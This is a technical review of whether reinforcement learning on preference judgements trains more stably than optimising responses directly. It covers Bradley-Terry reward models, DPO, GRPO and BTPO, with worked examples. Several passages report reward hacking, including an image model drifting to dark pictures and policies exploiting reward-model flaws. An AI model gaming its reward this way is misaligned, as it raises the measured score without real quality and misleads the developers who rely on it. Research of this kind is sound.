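# Judging versus generating: is reinforcement learning on preference judgements more stable than optimizing responses directly?

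## What it means to train on judging or on generating

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its first and longest phase of training teaches it to continue text from sources such as web pages and books. After this phase alone, it tends to ramble when a user wants an answer, so developers add a second phase, post-training, to steer it towards responses that people find good. Few people could write down what makes one explanation better than another, but most can pick the better of two. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the field to the question of whether such basic preference signals are enough to guide training on hard problems.

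A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that marks the preferred one. Developers usually train on these pairs with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, some procedure gives each output a number (the reward), and the training algorithm makes high-reward outputs more probable. They can train the model to judge, rewarding it when its verdict on the two responses matches the label, or to generate, rewarding it when its own response scores well. The same labels can be used for both, and it is not obvious which gives steadier training or a more accurate model.

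### One preference pair under each target

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Response A is "Dolphin and shark." Response B is a full sentence that lists sharks, whales and dolphins as common ocean animals. Suppose the label prefers A.

Under the judging target, the model reads the prompt and both responses, writes some reasoning and ends with a verdict. The verdict "A" gets a reward of 1 and "B" gets 0. The reward depends only on the verdict, so careful and careless reasoning get the same reward if they end in the same letter. The choice is a little tricky because B offers more information but names three animals when the user asked for two. An off-the-shelf Llama 3.1 model, acting as judge, gave B credit for the more comprehensive list. A version that Mahan and colleagues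 had trained on preference labels chose A, on the grounds that it answered the question directly.

In *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), the judge receives a prompt $x$ and two responses, $y_a$ and $y_b$, and writes a text $j$ that contains its verdict $\hat{l}$. It earns +1 if $\hat{l}$ matches the label $l$ and −1 if it doesn't.

Chen and colleagues treat the judge "as if it is a policy model". In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over the texts it may write. When the judge is the policy, each of those texts ends in a verdict.

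When a model is trained to generate, it is given only the prompt, without A or B, and writes its own response, perhaps "Octopus and tuna." A label that ranks A above B doesn't score this new response, so the score has to come from a second model trained on many labels or from a rule that can check the answer. The generator's reward is therefore an estimate unless the task allows such a check, whereas a judge's reward comes directly from the data.

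### Scalar reward models and the Bradley-Terry formula

Such an estimate normally comes from a scalar reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, without written reasoning. Developers usually start from a language model and, as Lambert describes, add a small output layer that turns its final internal state into a score.

Training rests on a statistical model of comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden strength $r$, and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their strengths:

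$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that A wins. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 0.73, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score for the same prompt. Training minimizes $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which is 0.31 for this pair if A is labeled the better response and 1.31 if B is. This is ordinary supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, although the task (ranking two given responses) is a judge's task.

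### Judges that write out their verdicts

A generative judge is a language model that returns its verdict or score as text, and a reasoning judge writes out its reasoning first. Such judges can be pairwise or pointwise, and Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds in *J1*. Their pairwise judge sees two responses together and names the better one, while their pointwise judge sees a single response and scores it from 0 to 10. The training data contained labelled pairs but no absolute scores, so to train the pointwise judge, they had it score the two responses in each pair separately and gave a reward of 1 when the preferred response scored higher.

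Pairwise judges often show position bias, meaning their verdict changes when the two responses are swapped. Whitehouse and colleagues put both orders of every pair in the same training batch, and one of their rewards requires the judge to get both orders right. A pointwise judge cannot have position bias because it scores each response separately.

In both formats the reward is verifiable because a rule computes it from a known answer, test or label. This allowed Whitehouse and colleagues to train on open-ended chat prompts, which have no correct answer, in the same way as on mathematics. However, the rule verifies agreement with the label, and a label can reflect one annotator's taste or how someone built the pair. To produce the rejected chat responses in the *J1* data, a language model distorted the user's instruction and then answered the distorted version. To judge such a pair "correctly",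 a model mostly has to notice which response answers the wrong question.

*Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2025) objects to this use of labels because a preference label is a relative statement, and a reward of 1 or 0 treats it like the answer to a sum. The Bradley-Terry loss weights each pair by the probability that the model currently assigns to the wrong ordering, so the model changes most on pairs it gets badly wrong and very little on pairs it already orders correctly with confidence. The simple reward lacks that weight. Restoring it takes some work because a reasoning judge samples a different chain of reasoning each time, so its score is random. The probability of the label becomes a ratio of averages over all the reasoning the judge might have written, and the paper's method estimates the gradient of that ratio by sampling.

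### Three ways to optimize a response

The classic procedure for the generating target is reinforcement learning against a learned reward. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm updates the policy so as to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The second term penalizes distance from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another), and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and prevents it from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

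When a rule can check the response, developers can drop the learned reward and use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs the tests for a piece of code. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) used correctness alone as the reward in its mathematics stage, and also left out the distance penalty to encourage exploration. This method is limited to certain tasks, since a rule could perhaps count the animals in the ocean example but could not grade a letter of condolence.

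Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) removes both the separate reward model and the sampling of new responses during training. Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective above, for which the best possible policy has a known form: $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

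where $Z(x)$ is a normalizing term that depends only on the prompt and is very expensive to compute. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. The loss for a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

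This is the loss of a scalar reward model, with probability ratios in place of scores. Suppose the policy has doubled the probability of response A, "Dolphin and shark", and halved that of response B since training began. With $\beta = 0.1$, the term inside $\sigma$ is 0.14, and the policy's implied probability that A is better is 0.53. Training would continue to raise the probability of A relative to B.

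DPO falls between judging and generating. It trains on fixed pairs of responses with a classifier's loss, as a judge might, but it produces a model that writes responses rather than verdicts. Evidence that DPO trains smoothly is therefore weak evidence about reinforcement learning on generated responses, and vice versa.

### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Both Chen and colleagues and Whitehouse and colleagues train their judges with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for models that solve mathematics problems. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an additional network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and compares each reward with the rest of the group. The result is the advantage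 of output $i$:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose a judge gives four verdicts on the ocean pair: A, B, A, A. The rewards are 1, 0, 1, 1, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each correct verdict has an advantage of 0.25 / 0.433, or about +0.58, and the wrong one has −0.75 / 0.433, or about −1.73. Every token of an output, including its reasoning, receives that output's advantage. The update makes the tokens of the three correct outputs somewhat more probable and those of the wrong output much less probable, with a limit on how far one step can go. The rewards of +1 and −1 that Chen and colleagues use give the same advantages, because the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation.

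The same holds when the policy is trained on generating. If it writes four responses and a scalar reward model scores them 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.4, the advantages are 0, −1.07, −0.53 and +1.60. Differences of a few tenths of a point weigh about as much as the difference between a right and a wrong verdict, whether they reflect quality or noise in the reward model.

If all four verdicts agree, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal. *Reasoning Curriculum* therefore keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect output. Lambert also reports the objection that dividing by the standard deviation inflates the advantages for prompts that the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong. In a group of eight, a correct output receives +2.65 if it is the only correct one, but +1 if four are correct. A variant, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the mean and skips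 the division, which would give +0.25 and −0.75 in the ocean example. The drawback, Lambert notes, is that the variant puts less weight on hard prompts where a single sample succeeds, and the model may have the most to learn from those.

### Four meanings of "stable"

Claims about stability in this literature concern at least four different properties.

Run stability means that reward, output length and distance from the starting model change smoothly during training, and that repeated runs end in roughly the same place. Rafailov and colleagues appear to mean this when they call reinforcement learning from human feedback "complex and often unstable". *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a study of how to collect preference data cheaply, repeated its DPO and reward-model training with five different random seeds, and then five times with one fixed seed to measure how much variation the computing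 system adds by itself. Across seeds, the reward model's overall score on the benchmark RewardBench 2 had a spread of about 0.011, but the spread reached 0.072 on the part that tests subtle differences in preference. A gap of about 0.01 between two methods, each trained once, can therefore be chance.

Order consistency is a property of the finished judge, and means that its verdict stays the same when the responses swap places. Whitehouse and colleagues report position-consistent accuracy on some benchmarks, which counts a pair only if the judge gets it right in both orders. Independent coin flips would score 25% on this measure. Llama 3.1 8B, before any training as a judge, scored 32.3% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines a broader, related fault: a reward model is unstable on a pair if some change to the responses flips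 the model's preference without altering their substance or the human preference. A scalar reward model always passes the swap test because it scores each response separately, but it can still be unstable in this broader sense. A pointwise judge that gave every response a 7 would be perfectly consistent but unable to distinguish good responses from bad ones.

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without raising the quality it is meant to measure. A training method resists it to the extent that the reward still tracks quality after optimization. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports that an image model trained to maximize a score drifted towards dark pictures, and drifted much less once the developers converted the same scores into win rates between images. A stable run doesn't rule out reward hacking, because the reward can rise smoothly and steadily while the policy exploits a flaw in the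 reward model.

The remaining sense of stability is accuracy that holds on new data. Mahan and colleagues trained generative judges with supervised learning and DPO on stored outputs. Their best judges roughly matched a Bradley-Terry reward model on held-out pairs from the training source, at 73 to 74%, and did considerably better than it on unfamiliar material. Feng and colleagues call the performance of judges trained with simple reinforcement-learning rewards "often unstable" and find the Bradley-Terry model more consistent across their benchmarks. The different training methods may explain why the findings differ. Neither result concerns how smoothly training runs.

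### When a judge supplies the reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback has always combined judging and generating: developers first fit a scorer to preference pairs, then optimize a policy against it. A trained generative judge can replace the scorer. A pointwise judge gives a score directly, but a pairwise judge's preference must be converted into one. Mahan and colleagues do this by inverting the Bradley-Terry formula. If the judge prefers a new response to a fixed reference response with probability $p$, the reward is $\log(p/(1-p))$. A probability of 0.5 gives a reward of 0, 0.73 gives about 1, and 0.95 gives about 2.9.

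Some researchers also test whether training a model on verdicts improves the responses it writes. This is a separate question from whether its verdicts make a good reward.

In a combined pipeline, the judge's errors become part of what the policy learns to produce. The judge's task is also harder than it was in training, where it ranked a fixed set of responses, because it now has to score the output of a policy that changes with every update. *DeepSeekMath* notes that its own reward model may become inadequate as the policy changes. Its iterative version of GRPO therefore retrains the reward model on fresh samples from the current policy, mixed with 10% of the older data.

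## Theoretical reasons why judging might be steadier, and their limits

Judging takes its reward from labels that stay fixed throughout training, so it avoids an obvious source of trouble, a learned scorer that needs fresh data as the policy changes. A verdict also has only two possible values. Even on a very hard pair, a judge is right some of the time, so its rewards vary and provide a training signal. These arguments mainly concern run stability, although fixed labels also matter for reward hacking.

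### Fixed labels and learned scores

As a generator's responses drift away from the pairs its reward model was trained on, it can raise its reward by producing more of any feature that the reward model overrates, such as length. A judge in training can't raise its reward this way, because the pairs and labels never change, and comparing its verdict with the label gives the right reward for any text it could write.

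Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measured how much scalar reward models depend on familiar responses. They trained five reward models for the same policy, the small open model Pythia-2.8B, and varied the share of prompts whose training pairs came from the policy. The remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback pairs ranked 76.2% of that dataset's pairs correctly, but only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy. Reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback but much less accurate on the policy's responses tended to cause reward hacking.

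The argument is sound while the judge is in training, but it supports verifiable rewards in general more than judging in particular. A generator also has a fixed reward if a program checks its answers against a known solution. The protection also ends when the judge's training ends. A judge can match labels by a shortcut, such as preferring the more polite response. Once developers use its verdicts to reward a generator, it has to score the same unfamiliar text as any other reward model.

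### The size of the output space

Training a pairwise judge that outputs a single letter plausibly has fewer ways to go wrong than training a generator, because the judge chooses between two verdicts while the generator chooses among all the texts it could write. This reason is weaker for a reasoning judge, which may write several hundred tokens before its verdict. GRPO applies the same advantage to all of those tokens, so training searches a space of texts about as large as a generator's. A pointwise judge also has more than two verdicts to choose from. The prompt that Feng and colleagues gave their pointwise judges allows 101 scores, from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1.

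Having only two verdicts also has an awkward side effect: a judge that cannot tell the responses apart is still right half the time.

### Mixed rewards on hard tasks

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which all rewards are equal. If each of $n$ outputs is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of such a group is $p^n + (1-p)^n$. For groups of eight this gives:

| Model and success rate | All eight wrong | All eight correct | Identical rewards |
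|---|---|---|---|
| Generator, 2% | 85.1% | under 0.1% | 85.1% |
| Judge, 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Judge, 95% | under 0.1% | 66.3% | 66.3% |

The generator gets no signal from about 85% of its groups. Developers would have to sample 35 responses per prompt for a better-than-even chance of getting at least one correct one. The judge is right 50% of the time, so its groups almost always contain both correct and incorrect judgements.

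This advantage depends on the success rate and has little to do with judging itself. A generator that solves each problem half the time would also get uninformative groups 0.8% of the time, and a judge that has become good at its task gets them two thirds of the time. The formula also applies only when $p$ is the success rate on one particular pair, and an average over a dataset can be misleading. For example, a judge with a position bias so strong that it always picks the first response is right on half of a shuffled dataset, but its eight verdicts on any given pair all agree, so it gets no training signal.

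Developers can also give a generator graded rewards on hard problems. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) examines rewards based on the probability a model assigns to a reference answer after its own reasoning. If the reward is the probability and starts out near zero, the model learns nothing. The logarithm of the probability separates good reasoning from bad much earlier. Reasoning that raises the probability from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand adds only 0.000009 to the probability, but 2.3 to its logarithm. But the approach needs a reference answer, and a preferred response is only loosely a reference answer, because it beat just one alternative.

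The more serious problem with the judge's mixed rewards is that random guessing also produces them. Suppose that on a hard pair, one reasoning text in ten identifies the decisive difference and reaches the correct verdict. The other nine miss it and reach either verdict with equal probability. The success rate is then 0.1 + 0.45, or 55%. A group of eight contains 4.4 correct verdicts on average, of which 3.6 follow from reasoning that missed the difference. GRPO makes those flawed texts more probable along with the sound ones.

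Over many groups, much of this cancels out. After the mean reward is subtracted, sound reasoning always earns +0.45, while unsound reasoning earns either +0.45 or −0.55 and averages −0.05, so the expected update favors sound reasoning. But any single group can be badly misleading. About 43% of groups contain no sound reasoning, and nearly all of those still have mixed rewards, so the judge updates on luck alone. A generator that succeeds 2% of the time has far fewer informative groups, but on a problem with a long numerical answer, its successes are much less likely to be accidents. The small verdict space therefore gives a judge more frequent but noisier updates, and it isn't clear from the theory which effect is larger.

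### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Razin and colleagues provide formal results on how the spread of rewards affects training. Their central quantity is the reward variance: how much the reward varies across the outputs that the policy is likely to write for a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least of the order

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

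where $\pi_0$ is the policy at the start of training. Earlier work had shown that the gradient (the direction and size of the update) shrinks as reward variance shrinks. The new step is to show that the higher derivatives shrink as well, so that the gradient cannot quickly recover during training.

For a reward of 1 or 0, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a judge that succeeds 50% of the time and 0.0196 for a generator that succeeds 2% of the time. The ratio is nearly 13 and its cube root is 2.3, so the bound on training time would be 2.3 times as long for the generator if everything else were equal. In practice it wouldn't be, because the bound also depends on output length, the distance penalty and the network itself. Razin and colleagues were writing about generators and ran no experiments on judges, but their theorem applies to any model that writes text token by token for a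 bounded reward, which includes a reasoning judge.

The theorem assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. An exact gradient averages over every text the model might write, so lucky verdicts cancel out. A real run estimates the gradient from a handful of samples. Razin and colleagues warn against confusing reward variance with the variance of gradient estimates, and the judge at 50% has a lot of both. The theorem shows that low reward variance slows training, but high reward variance may be only noise.

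A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes the true reward rise arbitrarily slowly, while some almost completely inaccurate one makes it rise fast. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, and a reward model can order all likely responses correctly while giving them nearly the same score. The proof assumes a simplified policy in which every possible output has its own adjustable parameter.

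The experiments used real language models and sampled gradients, with ArmoRM, a public reward model, standing in for the true reward. Razin and colleagues squeezed ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order, which gave a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of 0.111. The five trained reward models had variances of 0.314 to 0.630 and correctly ranked only 59 to 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs. Over three runs each, the squeezed model raised the true reward considerably more slowly than less accurate ones did. Across these six reward models, the increase in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. Six is a small sample, and the researchers built one of the models to demonstrate the effect. With longer training, the true reward under the less accurate models levelled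 off sooner and could fall, which is known as reward hacking.

These results matter for judges that will later supply rewards. The pointwise judges that Whitehouse and colleagues trained receive a reward of 1 whenever they score the preferred response higher, so scores of 7.1 and 7.0 earn the same reward as 9 and 2. That reward doesn't encourage the judge to spread its scores. A generator trained with a perfectly accurate judge could therefore still learn slowly, although GRPO's division by the standard deviation would enlarge the small gaps.

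### Whether verifying is easier than generating

Another argument for judging comes from computer science, where checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute or two, for example. If preferences work the same way, a model should need less data to learn to recognize what people like than to learn to write it.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) begin *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* with a result that counts against an advantage for judging. They prove that fitting a reward model and then optimizing a policy against it gives the same policy as DPO on the original pairs. The proof assumes perfect optimization, a best policy that the model can represent, and reward models and policies that can express the same set of reward functions. The reward model also cannot add information, because its scores come from the same labels.

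Training a reward model first helps in practice. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarize text in two ways, using DPO as the optimizer in both to make the comparison fair. In the first, they ran DPO directly on human preference pairs. In the second, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, a reward model trained on the same human pairs ranked them, and they ran DPO on the best and worst. The second method won by 10 to 12 percentage points, with GPT-4o as the evaluator, and the gap stayed roughly constant as they reduced the amount of preference data.

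One explanation assumes that the reward function is simpler than the best policy and that training can find simple functions from fewer examples. Under these conditions, learning the reward first narrows the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward. A further theorem shows that the two-stage procedure picks the most likely policy within this narrower set, provided the second stage loses nothing. The theorem doesn't show that the reward is simpler than the best policy, which depends on the task.

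Swamy and colleagues therefore looked for tasks where the difference in difficulty should disappear. With two-word summaries, the extra stage improved the win rate by about 1 point at most. They also replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure that roughly counts how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary. To compute this score, a model has to know the reference, and a model that knows the reference can write it out. The extra stage gave no improvement there. Both results fit the explanation. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed performance, which is evidence against the rival idea that more samples make optimization easier.

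This is fairly good evidence that a separate scorer improves the final generator on some tasks, but weak evidence about stability. The judge in these experiments is a scalar reward model trained by ordinary supervised learning, not by reinforcement learning on its verdicts, and the main outcome was the quality of summaries.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) complicates Swamy and colleagues' argument that learning DPO's implicit reward model amounts to learning the generator, and is just as hard. This reward model scores a response using the ratio of the policy's new probability for it to the old one. The paper proves that, on tasks with clearly correct and incorrect responses, the score can separate the two while the probability of a correct response grows by no more than a constant factor. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, and training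 doubles the probability of each correct solution while slightly lowering everything else. With $\beta = 0.1$, every correct solution now scores about 0.07 above every incorrect one, so the model ranks all such pairs correctly, but it still solves the problem only twice in a million attempts. Even an implicit reward model can therefore learn to verify without learning to generate, so if DPO's implicit scores generalize poorly, the difficulty of generation may not be the reason.

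### Written reasoning as a hidden variable

Feng and colleagues also object to a plain 1-or-0 reward on statistical grounds. The data contain a pair and a label but no reasoning, so the reasoning is a hidden variable, and calculating the probability of a label requires averaging over it.

Their judge reads one response and writes a thought $o$ about it. A further prompt then asks whether the response is good, and the probability of "Yes" as the next token is the score. The probability that the preferred response $y^+$ beats the rejected response $y^-$ is

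$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{p^+}{p^+ + p^-}, \qquad p^{\pm} = \mathbb{E}_{o}\big[\pi(\text{Yes} \mid x, y^{\pm}, o)\big].$$

Standard reinforcement learning maximizes an average of rewards, each of which belongs to one sampled output. The logarithm of this ratio of averages doesn't have that form. For the logarithm of a single average there is a common workaround, which is to maximize a lower bound (Jensen's inequality). Here the denominator enters with a minus sign, so the inequality runs in the wrong direction for it. Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization (BTPO), the method that Feng and colleagues propose, estimates the gradient directly. For the loss $\ell = -\log P$ it is

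$$\nabla \ell = -\frac{p^-}{p^+ + p^-}\big(\nabla \log p^+ - \nabla \log p^-\big).$$

The fraction in front is the probability of the wrong ordering, the weight that a plain 1-or-0 reward lacks. BTPO samples $n$ thoughts per response (four in the experiments) and replaces $p^+$ and $p^-$ with sample averages. The published formula for the estimated weight has the preferred response in the numerator, which must be a misprint, since it contradicts this gradient. The remaining terms follow from

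$$\nabla \log p \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} \omega_i \big(\nabla \log \pi(\text{Yes} \mid x,y,o_i) + \nabla \log \pi(o_i \mid x,y)\big), \qquad \omega_i = \frac{\pi(\text{Yes} \mid x,y,o_i)}{\sum_j \pi(\text{Yes} \mid x,y,o_j)}.$$

Suppose again that A is the preferred response in the ocean pair, that four thoughts about A lead to "Yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, and that the average for B is 0.4. The judge then prefers A with probability 0.6, and the pair gets a weight of 0.4. The four thoughts have $\omega$ values of 0.375, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.125. BTPO subtracts 1/4 from each, so the first thought becomes more probable, the last becomes less probable, and the middle two don't change. BTPO reverses the signs for the rejected response, so thoughts that made B look good become less probable.

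BTPO loses part of what makes the judging target attractive. The label is still fixed, but the reward for a thought comes from the judge's own "Yes" probability, which changes with every update. Feng and colleagues expect this dependency to cause instability, so they update the scoring first, recompute the weights, and then update the thoughts.

They compared the methods on four base models and three kinds of preference pair. The two larger models had these accuracies on held-out pairs, in percent:

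| Base model | Method | Helpful and harmless | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Scalar Bradley-Terry | 67.9 | 58.7 | 84.5 |
| | GRPO, pairwise | 64.7 | 52.2 | 53.7 |
| | GRPO, pointwise | 59.3 | 50.0 | 52.4 |
| | BTPO | 70.4 | 60.1 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar Bradley-Terry | 67.4 | 63.4 | 80.4 |
| | GRPO, pairwise | 65.3 | 53.4 | 50.2 |
| | GRPO, pointwise | 58.7 | 50.0 | 58.4 |
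| | BTPO | 72.2 | 65.2 | 84.2 |

(Another table in the paper gives 61.4 and 85.4 for BTPO with Qwen2.5 7B on the last two tasks.) BTPO came first in all twelve comparisons. Some of its leads are small given the sampling error of one to two points on test sets of 784 to 1,000 pairs, but chance is unlikely to explain a lead in all twelve. GRPO's results on mathematics are barely better than random guessing, so a two-way choice and a fixed label are not enough to make a judge accurate.

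The comparison isn't entirely even, because the GRPO judges had to write their verdicts in a set format and had no supervised warm-up. Feng and colleagues recorded any accuracy below 50%, typically a result of formatting errors, as 50%. BTPO reads its score from a token probability, so it cannot make such errors. As a check, Feng and colleagues tested the RM-R1 judge of Chen and colleagues, which had supervised training first, but it reached only 55.0% on the mathematics pairs. An ablation on Llama 3.2 3B is more convincing because the format stays the same. Without the weight on misordered pairs, BTPO's accuracy fell from 81.6 to 62.1% on mathematics and from 70.5 to 59.1% on helpfulness and harmlessness. These results concern the judging target, and they measure stability only as accuracy on new pairs.

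### What preference labels leave out

A judge that agrees with every label may still provide a poor training signal for a generator. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) ask how good a generator can become if its training data record which response is better but never by how much. They treat a language model as a fixed set of strategies from pretraining, plus a routing step that assigns each prompt to a strategy. They assume that post-training can change only the routing.

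The difficulty is easiest to see with a model that cannot tell three prompts apart and must use one strategy for all of them. Zhao and colleagues give an example of this kind, to which the numbers here are added. Suppose a direct strategy is worth 1, 1 and 0 on the three prompts, a cautious strategy 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, and a third strategy 0, 0 and 1. The cautious strategy has the highest total, at 2.3 against 2.0 for the direct one, but it loses to the direct strategy on two of the three prompts and never comes first. Zhao and colleagues rely on earlier work that equates standard reinforcement learning from human feedback with the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank. With two points for first place and one for second, the direct strategy beats the cautious one by 4 to 3.

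Their main theorem generalizes this. For any pretrained model with $m$ strategies and any algorithm that learns only from preference labels, there is some objective on which the best achievable model beats the trained one by a factor of order $\sqrt{m}$ or more. This holds even if developers collect unlimited, error-free labels during training. The theorem assumes that prompts far outnumber both the strategies and the model's internal representations of prompts, so that the model cannot always pick the ideal strategy. It is also a worst-case result, so it shows that a bad objective exists but not how often real objectives resemble it.

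Noisy labels can sometimes help, because under the Bradley-Terry formula the frequency of each preference reveals how far apart two responses are in utility. Earlier positive results depend on this. Zhao and colleagues answer that nobody can verify the formula in practice, and that a small change to it brings the problem back. If a response wins with probability $u_1/(u_1+u_2)$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the responses' utilities rather than their exponentials, the worst-case factor is of order $m$.

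Both theorems concern the generating target and do not limit a judge's accuracy, which is defined as agreement with the labels. But a generator that learns from such a judge still learns only from preference labels, so the theorems apply to it however well the judge reasons.

Zhao and colleagues think that reasoning models are especially vulnerable to this problem. These models often backtrack, stopping to revise an earlier step. Most of the backtracking in responses from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 was unnecessary. Like the cautious strategy in the example, backtracking is useful as a general policy across many problems, but on most of them it only adds words. The researchers selected 50 mathematics and reasoning questions and generated two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, acting as the annotator, preferred the answer without backtracking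 in a substantial majority of cases, under both detailed and minimal instructions. A human annotator might choose differently, and preferring the shorter of two correct answers is hardly a mistake. The researchers also didn't train a model on these labels, so the experiment doesn't show that such a model would reason worse.

A little information about magnitude would help a lot. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting-theory result that keeps the loss within a constant factor using numerical ratings whose number is proportional to $\log^2 m$. Annotators could provide such ratings by flagging especially poor responses or noting how strong a preference is.

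## Experiments on training judges: which methods are more accurate

In 2025 several groups trained judges in different ways on the same base model and the same preference pairs, which answers the question more directly than theory does. They measured accuracy on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of response pairs with known labels. In most of these results, stability therefore means accuracy that holds on new data, and in some it means order consistency. Benchmark scores don't measure what happens to a policy when the judge supplies its reward, and Razin and colleagues' results are a good reason not to assume that training with a more accurate judge produces a better policy.

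Three benchmarks recur in these experiments. RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs of responses on chat, safety and reasoning. RM-Bench has about 4,000 pairs that test whether a judge can detect small errors and avoid being swayed by style. PPE Correctness has 12,700 pairs drawn from tests with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code.

The scores all date from 2025. Whitehouse and colleagues' poster on J1 at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, repeated the original results, in which the strongest models compared with J1 were OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1. The scores are therefore evidence about training methods, but they don't show how these judges would rank against the models of late 2026.

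### How J1 makes verdicts checkable

The J1 training set has 22,000 synthetic pairs, 17,000 built from real user prompts and 5,000 from mathematics problems. For mathematics, the rejected response is a sampled solution with a wrong final answer. For user prompts, it is a response to a distorted version of the prompt. One original prompt describes a table, a bag and a box in a line, gives three contradictory statements about their order, and asks if the situation is possible. The distorted version changes the statements so that they are consistent. The rejected response says "possible", which is right for the distorted puzzle but wrong for the original. The judge sees only the original prompt, so the pair has a known label without a human annotator.

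Whitehouse and colleagues tried three pairwise formats on Llama 3.1 8B. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 61.8% when the judge wrote only a verdict, 61.3% when it wrote only a score for each response, and 59.7% when it wrote both. They also trained a "multitask" judge on the pairwise and pointwise formats at once. GRPO sampled five judgements per input. The training reward of the pairwise judges rose steadily and then levelled off, with about 500 tokens of reasoning per verdict, so their training runs were stable.

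Training raised the average score across five benchmarks from 48.3% to 61.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 64.3% to 75.0% for a 70B Llama model, and from 77.3% to 80.8% for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B gained the least, possibly because it already wrote long reasoning before this training. After training, it scored higher on average than DeepSeek-R1 (78.4%) and o3 (77.4%), although o3 still scored higher on two of the five benchmarks.

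### How large a gap can be chance

Most comparisons of judges rest on one training run per method. Whitehouse and colleagues repeated one measurement with eight random seeds and found a spread of only 0.1 points. But those seeds changed how a finished judge sampled its text, so the spread doesn't measure how much a second training run would differ.

One J1 ablation gives a rough idea of how much scores vary between training runs. The standard J1 reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, while the ablation made the reward for wrong verdicts negative. Under GRPO the two schemes should produce the same updates, unless they treat unreadable outputs differently. Yet the average score fell from 61.8% to 60.4%. The gap was 2.6 points on RM-Bench, too large to be explained by the number of test pairs, and 6.3 points on FollowBenchEval, which has only 205 pairs and tests instruction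 following. Differences of one or two points between judges are therefore weak evidence when each method was run once.

The J1 scores on RewardBench are probably also a little too high, because Whitehouse and colleagues used that benchmark to choose which version of each model to keep.

### Scalar reward models against generative judges

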